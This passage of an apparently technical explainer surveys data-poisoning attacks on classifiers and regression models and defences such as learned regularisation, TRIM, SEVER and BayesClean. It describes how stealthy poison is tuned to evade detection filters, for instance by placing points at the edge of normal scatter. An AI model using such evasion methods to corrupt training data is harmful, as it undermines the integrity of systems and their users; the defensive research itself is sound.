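These attackers also knew the test set. When they optimised against the training data instead, the min-max attack reached 19% on Enron, and the gradient attack fell from 18% to 11%. When the victim used logistic regression instead of the support vector machine the attackers expected, the loss filter removed much of the damage. The attacks were also less effective on two image datasets, including one of the digits 7 and 1, where earlier work had shown that the first two filters in the table give some guaranteed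 protection. The choice of digits may therefore have made filtering look better in the 2018 experiment than it generally is.

### Why the strength of regularisation matters

Regularisation limits the influence of the poison without removing any points. A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes H⁻¹ smaller and the parameters less sensitive to x_c. Adding it to the one-parameter example gives ŵ = (1 + x_c)/(2 + λ). The clean value is 1, and the trained parameter is:

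| Poison point | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_c = 1 (harmless) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| x_c = 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| x_c = 5 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The best λ rises from 0 to 4 as the attack gets stronger. A defender who chooses λ on clean data will have too little protection, but always using λ = 4 gives a poor model when nobody attacks. The penalty can only pull ŵ towards zero, so regularisation does not help when x_c = −1, because ŵ is then 0 whatever λ is.

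Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by keeping λ fixed as the poison changed. One of these was Xiao and colleagues' study of LASSO and ridge regression. In their own formulation, the defender chooses λ to lower the loss on a small trusted validation set, and the attacker chooses the poison to raise the same loss:

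min over λ, max over the poison points, of L(D_val, ŵ).

The poison points and λ both affect every training step, so one backward pass through a simulated training run gives their gradients. The algorithm then updates the poison points by gradient ascent and λ by gradient descent.

In the 2023 extension of this work, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked logistic regression and small networks on three pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images, and the defender had 500 or 1,000 trusted ones.

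Logistic regression was very vulnerable without regularisation, and nearly as vulnerable when the researchers chose the regularisation strength λ by cross-validation on clean data. A large fixed λ kept the error fairly stable under attack but raised it without poison, especially for aeroplanes and frogs. With λ learned from the trusted images, the error rose only moderately under attack and stayed low without one. The learned λ grew with the share of poison and then levelled off. Penalties on squared weights and on absolute weights gave similar protection.

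Regularisation helped the networks even more. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests that the poison affects those layers most. But separate values gave about the same test error as a single λ for all layers.

A larger trusted validation set did not always help the defender, because the attacker in these experiments optimised against the same images. The larger set lowered test error under attack for aeroplanes and frogs but raised it for digits and clothing.

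These results probably overstate the protection somewhat, because the search for poison points has to follow a λ that keeps changing, and a better search might do more damage.

### When a stronger penalty helps the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation could make poisoning more damaging. They made poison for a victim model with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, then trained victims with λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Under the filter on distance to the class average, the error generally rose with λ. Their explanation is that a strongly regularised model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data well, so it makes more errors on clean data.

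A stronger regularisation penalty sometimes helped the loss filter catch the poison. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks worked better against less regularised models, in experiments that used no filter and had few training images relative to the number of pixels.

The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. One plausible explanation for the disagreement is that a penalty helps most against poison that produces large weights, as it did in the 2023 experiments without regularisation. Poison that has to get past a filter may do its damage in other ways. A larger λ is not necessarily safer, so a defender should test it on trusted data.

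### Stealthy poison in regression

In regression the model predicts a number instead of a class, so the attacker can change labels by small amounts too. In their 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the attacker two goals, combined as

α · (damage) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection).

Here a larger α means more damage, the opposite of pGAN. The risk is the product of two losses, measured from lines one standard deviation above and below the clean model's prediction. Suppose the clean model predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A poison label of 12 has zero risk because it lies on the upper line, while a label of 10 has a risk of 4 and a label of 14 has a risk of 36. The stealthiest points are therefore at the edge of the normal scatter, where they still pull the model to one side. The attacker divides each goal by a reference value because otherwise one can dominate the other,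 and the points jump from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking data.

The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The researchers tested three defences on loan rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% poison:

- **TRIM** repeatedly trains on the examples with the smallest errors.
- **Huber regression** gives large errors less weight than squared error does.
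- **SEVER** removes examples whose gradients are unusual.

With α = 0.1, the stealthiest setting, most of the defences gave a larger test error than no defence. This was also true of networks with two hidden layers. Even with α = 1, where the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only when the share of poison was below about 15%. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, though.

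The defences may have failed partly because of their settings. The researchers set the filters to reject 40% of the training data, whatever the real share of poison. At 5% poison, such a filter has to discard genuine examples making up at least 35% of the training set. The researchers point out that a defender can't know the right percentage in advance, which is a fair objection to these methods, but a lower rejection rate might have done less harm.

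Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need the number of poison points. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects examples that lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the estimated uncertainty, so the accepted range widens as the attack grows. On a toy problem, TRIM began to miss poison points at about 24% poison even when given their exact number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean did better than most other defences once poison exceeded about 20–30%.

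In the experiments, BayesClean rejected every example more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that includes about 62% of clean examples. (The printed rule compares absolute values instead of measuring the distance from the prediction. This is probably a misprint, because the rule would accept a label of 0 when the prediction is 10.) The threshold also excludes the region one standard deviation from the prediction, where this attack tends to place its points. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could move the points closer to the prediction, but the paper does not test this.

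### Defences against metagradient attacks on deep networks

The 2023 and 2026 experiments differentiated through training, but their networks had only two small hidden layers. Müller and colleagues' filter restored much of a convolutional network's accuracy after a back-gradient attack, but the attacker had not tried to avoid detection.

None of these papers tests a defence against Engstrom and colleagues' 2025 attack on CIFAR-10. That attack required only that the poison have valid pixel values and label probabilities, so a filter might catch much of it. But the attacker could add a penalty for detectability to the loss and differentiate it in the same backward pass, as the regression study did.
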